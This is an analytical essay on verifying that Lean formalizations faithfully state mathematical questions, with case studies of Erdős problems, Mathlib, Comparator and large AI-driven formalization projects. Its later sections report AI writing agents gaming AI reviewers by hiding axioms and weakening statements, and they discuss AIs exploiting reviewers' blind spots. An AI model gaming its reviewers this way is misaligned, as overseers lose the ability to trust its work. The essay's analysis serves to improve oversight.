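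A program can compare rival formalizations with each other without reading the original English. Li and colleagues' search program uses no AI model and takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. *Safe Autoformalization* similarly uses a solver to order the candidate formulas from strongest to weakest, and uses a language model only for questions that refer to the original English.

One of its examples is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A strict formula requires both sides to present certificates, and a weaker one accepts any valid credentials. Without any information about why the rule exists, the solver can show that the two formulas differ on a request with a valid key but no certificate. A person could then decide whether that request should be allowed.

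The person's answers give the system only a little information about what that person wants. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so two answers can distinguish at most four formal statements, and ten at most 1,024. If the person answers that 9 should count, the system learns something about this question, much as it would from a field convention, but almost nothing about which mistakes the person overlooks.

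Longer answers can reveal more. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), an AI asks a limited number of questions about a programming task before another model writes the Lean specification. The replies are in ordinary language and can convey much of the correct specification's structure. This helps the translation, but free conversation also exposes how a person reasons and explains things.

A system that kept thousands of short answers from the same reviewer, including the wrong ones, could learn which kinds of cases that reviewer gets wrong. Its developers can limit this by using each answer only for the statement it concerns, deleting it afterwards and never training on it.

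They should also limit the system's choice of cases. A system with some information about reviewers could pick the separating case they are most likely to misjudge, and so get them to reject the right statement. A fixed rule, such as always asking about the smallest separating case, would remove most of that freedom, and a separate program could check that the system had followed the rule.

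## Trusted libraries of definitions

A reviewer's answer about a separating case settles one point in one formal statement, whereas checking a definition benefits every later statement that uses it. In a trusted library, people check the definitions once, and a reader of a new statement then has to check only how it combines them.

The odd order theorem shows how short that reading can be. The theorem is that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means it can be built from commutative groups. According to Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, a Lean benchmark included the theorem, stated using Mathlib's definitions and independently of the project that later proved it. The benchmark accepted that project's proof in July 2026. A reader who trusts Mathlib's definitions of "group", "finite", "odd" and "solvable" can check the statement in a minute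 without reading the proof.

### How Mathlib chooses definitions

Anyone can propose a definition for Mathlib, but it enters the library only after human review. Contributors often have several equivalent or related definitions to choose from. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* describes how they often settle on one through long trial and error, formalizing standard theorems about each candidate and discarding the unwieldy ones.

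That process selects for convenience, but it also exposes many mistakes. If someone defined "prime" to include 1, they would soon fail to prove that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, because 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

A checked statement may need to be checked again, because Mathlib's contributors sometimes replace a definition with a better one. *Formal Conjectures* notes that such updates can change what an existing statement means, so it keeps frozen copies of its problems tied to particular versions of Lean and Mathlib.

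Review also takes time. *Formal Conjectures* keeps 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, partly because a new conjecture would otherwise have to wait for Mathlib's reviewers and then for a monthly release. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman says that the pool of proposed changes is growing, partly because of AI coding tools, and is putting pressure on the reviewers' limited time.

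### How Comparator protects a checked statement

A checked definition is useful only if the proof uses the same one. Suppose someone submits a proof of Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, but redefines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1". The theorem statement would still look correct, but the proof would be easy, because every even number from 6 upwards is 3 plus an odd number greater than 1.

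Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, catches this substitution because the submission's definition of "prime" differs from the one in the trusted file. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, it compiles the two files separately and restricts what their code can change, then compares them.

A correct definition written differently would also fail, because Comparator tests whether definitions are identical, not whether they are equivalent. This strictness prevents it from matching unrelated theorems, as equivalence tests can.

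Comparator is easier to fool when a problem leaves a blank for the answer. In one example on its page, the solver must complete "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___" with "true" or "false" and prove the result. A solver could fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the sentence trivially provable. The page therefore recommends that a further checker, possibly a person, examine every answer of this kind.

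*Formal Conjectures* now avoids the problem for yes-or-no questions by stating the claim directly, so a solver must prove either the claim or its negation. This does not work for a question such as "What is the smallest n with this property?", because a solver could still answer by restating the question. Lean can confirm that such an answer is correct, but somebody has to decide whether it is informative.

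### Characterization theorems

Some definitions can be checked without comparing them with anyone's idea of the concept. A characterization theorem shows that only one mathematical structure, up to renaming its elements, has certain properties. If a prover shows that a library's definition has those properties, the definition describes the right structure, however odd its construction looks.

The real numbers are the standard example. Mathlib constructs them from sequences of fractions, while many textbooks construct them by cutting the fractions into a lower and an upper part. Both constructions have these properties:

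- **Field:** the elements can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) under the usual rules.
- **Ordered:** any two elements can be compared, in a way that fits with addition and multiplication.
- **Complete:** every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

The fractions form an ordered field but are not complete. For instance, the positive fractions whose squares are below 2 have upper bounds, but no least upper bound among the fractions. The complex numbers form a field, but no order makes them an ordered field.

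Mathlib's *Conditionally complete linear ordered fields* proves that any complete ordered field matches the real numbers in exactly one way that preserves its structure. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Every ordered field contains a copy of the fractions, made from 1, 1 + 1 and so on.
2. Completeness rules out infinitely large elements, and it follows that there is a fraction between any two different elements.
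3. Each element is therefore determined by the fractions below it.
4. Matching elements that have the same fractions below them gives the correspondence.

A prover could find this argument, and Lean can check it, without any information about what people think real numbers are.

People still have to decide whether these properties express what they mean by "real number", and which meaning of "complete" to use. Some mathematicians call an ordered field complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Certain fields with infinitely small elements also meet that condition, so it does not single out the real numbers. nLab's *real number* notes that the choice of definition still matters in constructive mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. There, the two constructions from fractions can give different results.

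The theorem also does not test later definitions, such as the value Lean assigns to the square root of −1. But it makes the remaining judgment much easier, because more mathematicians can assess three familiar properties than can assess Mathlib's code.

Many concepts have no such theorem because mathematicians use the same word for different things. In the Lean forum discussion *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, Chow (2025) mentions the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Some authors measure frequency in cycles and others in radians, which differ by a factor of 2π, so the constants in their theorems differ too. For example, a signal cannot be narrow in both time and frequency, and the product of the two spreads is at least 1/2 in radians and at least 1/(4π) in cycles. A statement that gives the bound as 1/2 is false if the library measures in cycles. The theory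 works equally well under either convention, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

In the same discussion, Kevin Buzzard suggested that Mathlib should become a "canonical" source for every definition in use. James Hanson called the idea ridiculous, partly because Mathlib's definitions are designed to suit Lean. For example, Mathlib defines groups written with multiplication separately from those written with addition, which no textbook would do. Hanson's objection is a good reason not to make mathematicians adopt Mathlib's definitions, but it matters less for checking statements, because a reader only needs to know what those definitions are.

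### Statements that need thousands of new lines

Mathlib does not yet cover every concept mathematicians want to use. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib because, as the Xena Project explains, the library lacks concepts such as the cycle class map. This map connects shapes defined by equations with the topology of the space that contains them.

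The classification of finite simple groups poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents produced a Lean proof about 43.1 million lines long in 24 days.

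The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups. Reading them at one minute per line would take about 93 hours. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

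Tau Ceti differs from the original idea of a trusted library because people do not review each definition. They write the plans and the review criteria, while AI systems write the code and review one another's work. The criteria include checking for misformalizations and vacuous statements. The project describes definitions formalized by AI as "a priori, untrustworthy" and expects trust to come later, as further theorems build on them. Its developers are also working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions.

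Links to a human text can make such an audit easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes an AI-written library of about 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Every definition and theorem has a tag that links it to the text. A specialist who doubts a definition therefore knows what to compare it with, though the link does not prove that the two match.

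An earlier attempt to state the classification in Lean shows why definitions need testing as well as reading. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) described a statement of the theorem without its proofs. The statement defined most of the sporadic groups by presentations, lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. A small slip in a presentation can produce a completely different group. For example, the equations a² = 1, b³ = 1 and (ab)⁵ = 1 define a simple group with 60 elements. Changing the 5 to a 4 gives a group with 24 elements that is not simple, and Lean would accept either definition.

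Proving facts about a group can reveal such a slip. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves their sizes and simplicity. For a sporadic group, this is nearly as good as a characterization theorem, because the classification of finite simple groups implies that no other simple group has the same size. Höhn's definitions are separate from Tau Ceti's, but a prover could try to show that corresponding definitions describe the same group.

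### When a proof supports its own statement

Buzzard considers the proof itself "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement of the classification is correct. In this case the proof rules out many possible mistakes in the statement, even though Lean would also accept a proof of a misformalization.

According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If Tau Ceti's definition of J₁, one of the sporadic groups, described some other group by mistake, J₁ would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist.

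The argument extends to all the sporadic groups together. Suppose the definitions of "finite", "simple" and the infinite families are right, and each of the 26 remaining entries describes exactly one group. Those entries must then cover all 26 sporadic groups, so each must describe a different one, and the only possible mistake is that some of their names are swapped.

The proof does not rule out a list that is too broad. If one entry mistakenly covered every simple group with an even number of elements, the theorem would still be true but much weaker. Someone could exclude this by also proving that everything on the list is a finite simple group and that each sporadic entry describes only one group. They would still need to check that the entries describe groups explicitly. A list with the single entry "all finite simple groups" is complete and contains nothing extra, but it is useless because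 it only restates the problem, like answering the question about the Riemann hypothesis with "the Riemann hypothesis".

A proof is therefore evidence that the formal statement is faithful if people already have good reason to believe the theorem and most of the likely mistakes would make the statement false. For an open question, nobody knows whether the faithful version is true, and a flawed version may be much easier to prove.

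Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of formal statements are flawed and that a prover can prove one in five of the flawed ones. It also proves 90 percent of the faithful statements of known theorems, where it has proofs to follow, but only 2 percent of the faithful statements of hard open questions.

| | Known theorems | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and proved | 4% | 4% |
| Faithful and proved | 72% | 1.6% |
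| Share of proved statements that are flawed | 5% | 71% |

Proving a formal statement lowers the chance that it is flawed from 20 to 5 percent if the theorem is already known, but raises it to 71 percent if the question is open. The proof of the classification therefore gives some assurance about Tau Ceti's definitions. The 10,000 lines of definitions for the Hodge conjecture have no comparable support while the conjecture is open, but proving known results about them would help, as test lemmas do for smaller definitions.

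A proof of an open question can provide useful information about its statement. The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 in *Formal Conjectures* included an extra condition by mistake. The AI system Aristotle proved the statement without using that condition, so the proof also worked for the version without it.

Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps. In 2026, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both using statements that were already in *Formal Conjectures*. The provers therefore could not choose easier statements, though the existing ones could still have contained mistakes.

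### Erdős problem 274

A statement can be wrong even if every definition it uses is right. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets that all have different sizes. A coset is a subgroup, or a copy of one shifted by an element of the group. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 form a group if addition starts again from 0 after 5. The even numbers are a subgroup, and the odd numbers are its other coset.

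An early Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. For sets, `Partition` means what a reader would expect, that the parts don't overlap and together contain every element. But Mathlib defines it more generally. For subgroups, the parts only have to generate the whole group, so every element must be a combination of elements from different parts but doesn't have to belong to any of them.

In the group of integers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes. Together they generate the group, since 3 + 4 = 1 and 1 generates it. They therefore form a partition under Mathlib's definition, but they do not partition the group's elements, because both contain 0 and neither contains 1 or 5.

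Under the intended meaning, this group is not an example. Its cosets can have 1, 2, 3 or 6 elements, so the only possible combination of different sizes is 1 + 2 + 3. A coset with three elements contains all the even numbers or all the odd ones, and a coset with two elements contains one even number and one odd, so the two always overlap.

The early Lean version also required a single yes-or-no answer that held for every group with more than one element, whereas Erdős asked whether some group can be divided in this way. With Mathlib's `Partition`, the answer is yes for the group with six elements and no for the group with two, so neither answer was provable.

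The corrected version defines an "exact covering" as cosets that do not overlap and together contain every element of the group. Its documentation includes a warning that this definition differs from `Partition`. The question the corrected version formalizes is whether such a group exists.

Mathlib's definition of `Partition` was correct. A reviewer could have approved it, and Comparator would have confirmed that a proof used exactly that definition. The first mistake was assuming that the definition meant the same thing for subgroups as for sets, and the second was an ordinary error in logic. Reviewing the library once would not have prevented either. A reader has to know what each definition means in the setting where the statement uses it, not just recognize its name.

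### What a library settles in advance

Mathlib's contributors defined "prime" to exclude 1, which settled that part of the word's meaning for everyone who later uses it in a Lean statement. A checker therefore does not have to ask each mathematician whether 1 counts as prime. This works because people who ask about primes normally intend the usual definition, even if they could not state it precisely.

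A library can include several definitions of a term whose usage varies, but it cannot settle which one a particular question requires. *Formal Conjectures* contains carefully tested definitions of more than one kind of density. With these, each reading of Erdős problem 741 can be stated exactly, but they don't show which one Erdős meant.

Some conventions apply to whole questions rather than to individual words. Specialists read Ben Green's problem 58 as a question about large N, although no term in it means "large". The factorials, divisibility and logarithm in Erdős problem 728 all have standard definitions, but the problem is missing a bound that even a perfect library of definitions would not supply.

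A trusted library settles in advance the part of intent that askers share when they use a field's standard terms. It records this shared meaning as definitions, so a science-only AI can use them without learning who chose them or why. The library does not determine which definitions a particular question needs, how they fit together, or whether the question as worded matches what its author wanted to know.

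## Review by authors, experts and communities

No library can show whether a question's wording matches what its author meant to ask, so somebody has to judge that. The author, a specialist in the subject or an open community of mathematicians could do so, and each would bring different knowledge to the task.

An author usually knows the most about the intent behind a question. Ben Green, for example, could tell researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions. But an author may be unable to read Lean. An author may also never have considered the case on which two formal versions differ, and any answer is then a new decision rather than a memory of what was meant.

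A specialist knows the field's conventions and what would make a question trivial, but can only infer what another person wanted. A community can search more old papers than any one specialist, but none of its members is obliged to look, and a statement may have drawn no complaints only because nobody has read it.

Reviewers of Erdős's problems can't ask him what he meant, so they have to infer it from his papers and habits. They consider what he knew, what he would have found too easy, and whether he worded the question differently elsewhere. Having people check that a formal statement matches his question therefore still requires a model of his intent, but the reviewers hold it instead of the AI. Kumar and Garrabrant would count that as a gain, since they aimed to keep such models out of the AI.

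### How projects organize review

At *Formal Conjectures*, human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution. Before the first release in May 2025, the project also had its general setup and initial problems audited by six experts: Johan Commelin, Kevin Buzzard, Oliver Nash, Bhavik Mehta, Floris van Doorn and Jason Rute. The audit was not completely independent, because Mehta had helped shape the project's scope and its versions of several problems.

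Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools. If someone proves a statement of an open problem, people inspect the statement again before counting the problem as solved. Corrections go into the next numbered version of the benchmark, not into the frozen copies.

Human review still misses faults. The later audit that found 14 unfaithful statements among 100 examined statements already in the collection. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their offshoots. Not every finding is a misformalization, but 398 were confirmed mechanically, for example by a counterexample or a proof that a theorem was vacuous.

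Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems site has a forum with a thread for each problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) thanks eight participants in one thread, three of them known only by usernames. Kevin Barreto produced the original proofs and Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to simplify them. A participant's anonymity matters more when they claim to know what Erdős would have wanted than when they post a proof or an old paper, which others can check.

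Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* report faulty wording to Bloom, who regularly revises the site. The revisions help later readers, but they can also turn a guess about intent into the official wording. A reviewer who compared a Lean statement with that wording would then find a perfect match, even if the guess was wrong. The site asks people to refer to Erdős's original papers, where they can check the guess.

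FrontierMath Erdős has 68 Lean statements. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of them from *Formal Conjectures* and used an AI system to write the other 18. Bloom checked each of those 18 against the original problem, and also chose which reading to use when a problem was ambiguous.

Problem 508 asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark accepts only claims that a system can prove or disprove. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore wrote three claims, one for each number. Erdős popularized this problem but did not pose it, so even a perfect record of his intentions would not show what the person who posed it meant.

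Few people know Erdős's problems as well as Bloom does, but if he misunderstands one, the mistake could affect both his site and the Lean statement he compares with it. A second reviewer would be more likely to notice the mistake.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Alexeev used Aristotle to prove the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, called bases, that are all at least 3 and satisfy this condition:

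1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. Erdős asked it in two versions:

- **Easier version:** the sum can include 1, which is the zeroth power of every base.
- **Harder version:** the bases have no common factor, and the sum can include only kth powers and higher, for any chosen k ≥ 1.

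The easier version has a short proof, which begins by listing all the powers in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7, the list is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on.

1. Suppose the powers listed so far add up to T and can make every number from 0 to T. Let x be the next power.
2. For each base d, the powers listed so far add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power of d not yet listed. Since dᵉ is at least x, this is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
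3. Adding these amounts for all the bases shows that T is at least x − 1, by the condition on the bases.
4. So there is no gap between T and x, and with x included the powers can make every number up to T + x.

Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3, so the argument fails immediately because no sum equals 1 or 2. The harder problem is whether only finitely many numbers are missing. It needs the condition about common factors because if all the bases were even, for example, their powers could never add up to an odd number.

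Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread on the Lean forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where mathematicians discussed the proof. Within an hour, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Bloom then explained that Aristotle had solved the easier version, which Erdős had asked alone in two little-known problem collections, published in 1997 after his death. The harder version came from a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Li, and the AI's proof appeared to have no bearing on it.

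Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and "simply miswrote" it in those collections, but called this pure speculation. As a reason to doubt it, he noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its four authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős could have meant to ask the easier question. In the same discussion, James Hanson thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the statement down wrong.

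These mathematicians had the same papers and agreed about what each version said, but they could not establish which version Erdős had meant to ask in the two later collections. Bloom proposed keeping the problem open on the site, with the harder version as its main statement, and recording the easier version as solved. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved only one version. Recording both versions let them credit the proof without deciding which one Erdős had meant.

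### Meta's 26 textbooks

When a company formalizes whole textbooks, people cannot hold a discussion like that about every statement. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta whose AI agents translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Three AI judges scored each translated statement from 0 to 5 for fidelity, proof soundness and code quality. A statement needed at least 3 on each to pass, and 2,855 of the 4,007 target statements did.

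Meta then asked mathematicians with Lean expertise to review one of the books, Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics. The AI judges had passed 37 of its 39 target statements. The experts approved most of the book but objected to the final two results, which depend on axioms the AI had added instead of proving what it needed.

One of those results, about eigenvalues, also had a faulty definition. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The Lean definition omitted "nonzero", so every number would count as an eigenvalue, because v = 0 satisfies the equation for every λ.

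The experts also noted that the content of three other results had changed. Lemma 6 assumed a formula that it should have proved, Corollary 7 replaced a claim about two particular eigenvalues with a more general one, and half of Theorem 6.9 left out the group action that the theorem is about. The judges rejected only two statements in the whole book, so if they graded the same version, at least three of these five results passed.

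Rammal and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed with the AI judges and that their review made the judges more trustworthy. That fairly describes the book as a whole, but the experts judged that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully", and those are the hardest for a reader to check. The book was also easier for the system than most, with a pass rate of 95 percent compared with 71 percent overall, so the review is weak evidence about the other 25 books. A month later, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on "faithfulness checking" among the project's next steps.

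The experts welcomed one departure from the text. Stanley stated in Theorem 9 that any number with absolute value 1 in a field generated by a root of unity is also a root of unity (a number with some positive power equal to 1). This is false for (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 but no positive power equal to 1. The Lean version added the missing condition that the number be an algebraic integer.

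Bastounis and colleagues consider a translation of a whole text unfaithful if it replaces a claim with a different one that can be proved. By that standard the corrected theorem is unfaithful, although Stanley presumably wanted a true theorem. Meta was similarly strict, telling its AI reviewers to reject any condition absent from the book unless it followed from the book's assumptions. Reviewers who applied this rule strictly would have rejected both the bad assumption in Lemma 6 and the good one in Theorem 9, but the AI reviewers accepted both.

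### OpenAI's Lean files

In OpenAI's October 2026 release, about 13 percent of the Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. Anyone who can read both documents can find these gaps by comparing the Lean file with the theorem printed in the paper, without judging the author's intent.

The file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder of challenges for Comparator. Comparator could therefore accept a proof of the file's theorem without anyone noticing that the theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI could have made this obvious by listing each Lean theorem with the matching numbered result in its paper.

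In November, Buzzard wrote on the Xena Project blog that people had not yet systematically checked many of the papers, though they could have. A reviewer sometimes needs the developer's help to start. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine.

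### How often reviewers disagree

Figures on how often experts disagree about fidelity are hard to find, but there is some evidence about proofs. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to Erdős problem 1051, four considered it correct and one did not. They differed over whether a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems" was good enough.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, 30 experts refereed 39 written proofs. Each proof had two or three referees, and names were withheld on both sides. The same procedure could be used to measure disagreement about formal statements.

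Such a procedure could also estimate how many faults everybody missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts separately review the same statements. The first finds 10 faults, the second finds 8, and 4 of the faults are found by both. The first expert found half of the second's faults, so if they worked independently, the first probably found about half of all faults. That implies about 20 faults in total. Together the experts found 14, so they missed about 6.

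If both experts tend to overlook the same things, such as the case n = 0, the true number of faults is higher than the estimate. The estimate also covers only faults that both experts would accept once someone pointed them out. It doesn't cover the disagreement over the two versions of problem 124, because a reader can understand both versions perfectly and still be unsure which one Erdős meant. Reviewers should record that kind of disagreement separately, since adding more reviewers will not settle it.

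### When the AI learns what reviewers accept

An AI that learns which faults reviewers overlook can make their shared blind spots more harmful. Meta's system provides some evidence of this, although its reviewers were also AI agents. Rammal and colleagues report that the agents writing the Lean code sometimes cheated by hiding axioms, weakening statements or replacing a complicated object with a simpler one. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but the writing agents then hid axioms in subtler ways.

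The writers could adapt without further training. After a failed attempt, another agent read the reviewer's comments and wrote a guide, which the next writer had to read before trying again. The writers' and reviewers' instructions also contained the same list of forbidden tricks, so the writers could see both what to avoid and what the reviewers would look for.

Developers have a good reason to supply such feedback. In a test on Stanley's book, Meta's full system completed 77 percent of the targets within a fixed budget, compared with 57 percent without the agent that wrote the guides. But AI judges decided which targets were complete, so part of the improvement could have come from getting better at satisfying the judges.

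Human reviewers can teach an AI in the same way, especially if they publish their comments and developers train later models on them. Falling rejection rates would not reveal the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI writes 1,000 statements, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious faults but only 10 percent of subtle ones:

| | Before feedback | Honest improvement | Better concealment |
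|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with obvious faults | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Statements with subtle faults | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Unfaithful but accepted | 100 | 90 | 180 |

Rejections fall by at least 80 percent in both of the later cases. Slightly fewer unfaithful statements get through with honest improvement, but the number nearly doubles with better concealment. Training that rewards accepted statements, whether or not they are faithful, is enough to produce such concealment, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

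To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to audit a random sample of the accepted statements using people or methods the AI has not learned from. Reviewers can also stay independent by reading the question and writing down a few test cases before they see the Lean version. Meta told its AI reviewers to read the textbook directly rather than rely on the writers' notes, and human reviewers could follow the same rule.

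The auditors' findings lose some of their value once the AI receives them as feedback. A project can correct the faulty statements without showing the AI what the auditors found, but the AI may then keep making the same mistakes. If the project shares the findings, it will need new auditors or new methods for the next audit.
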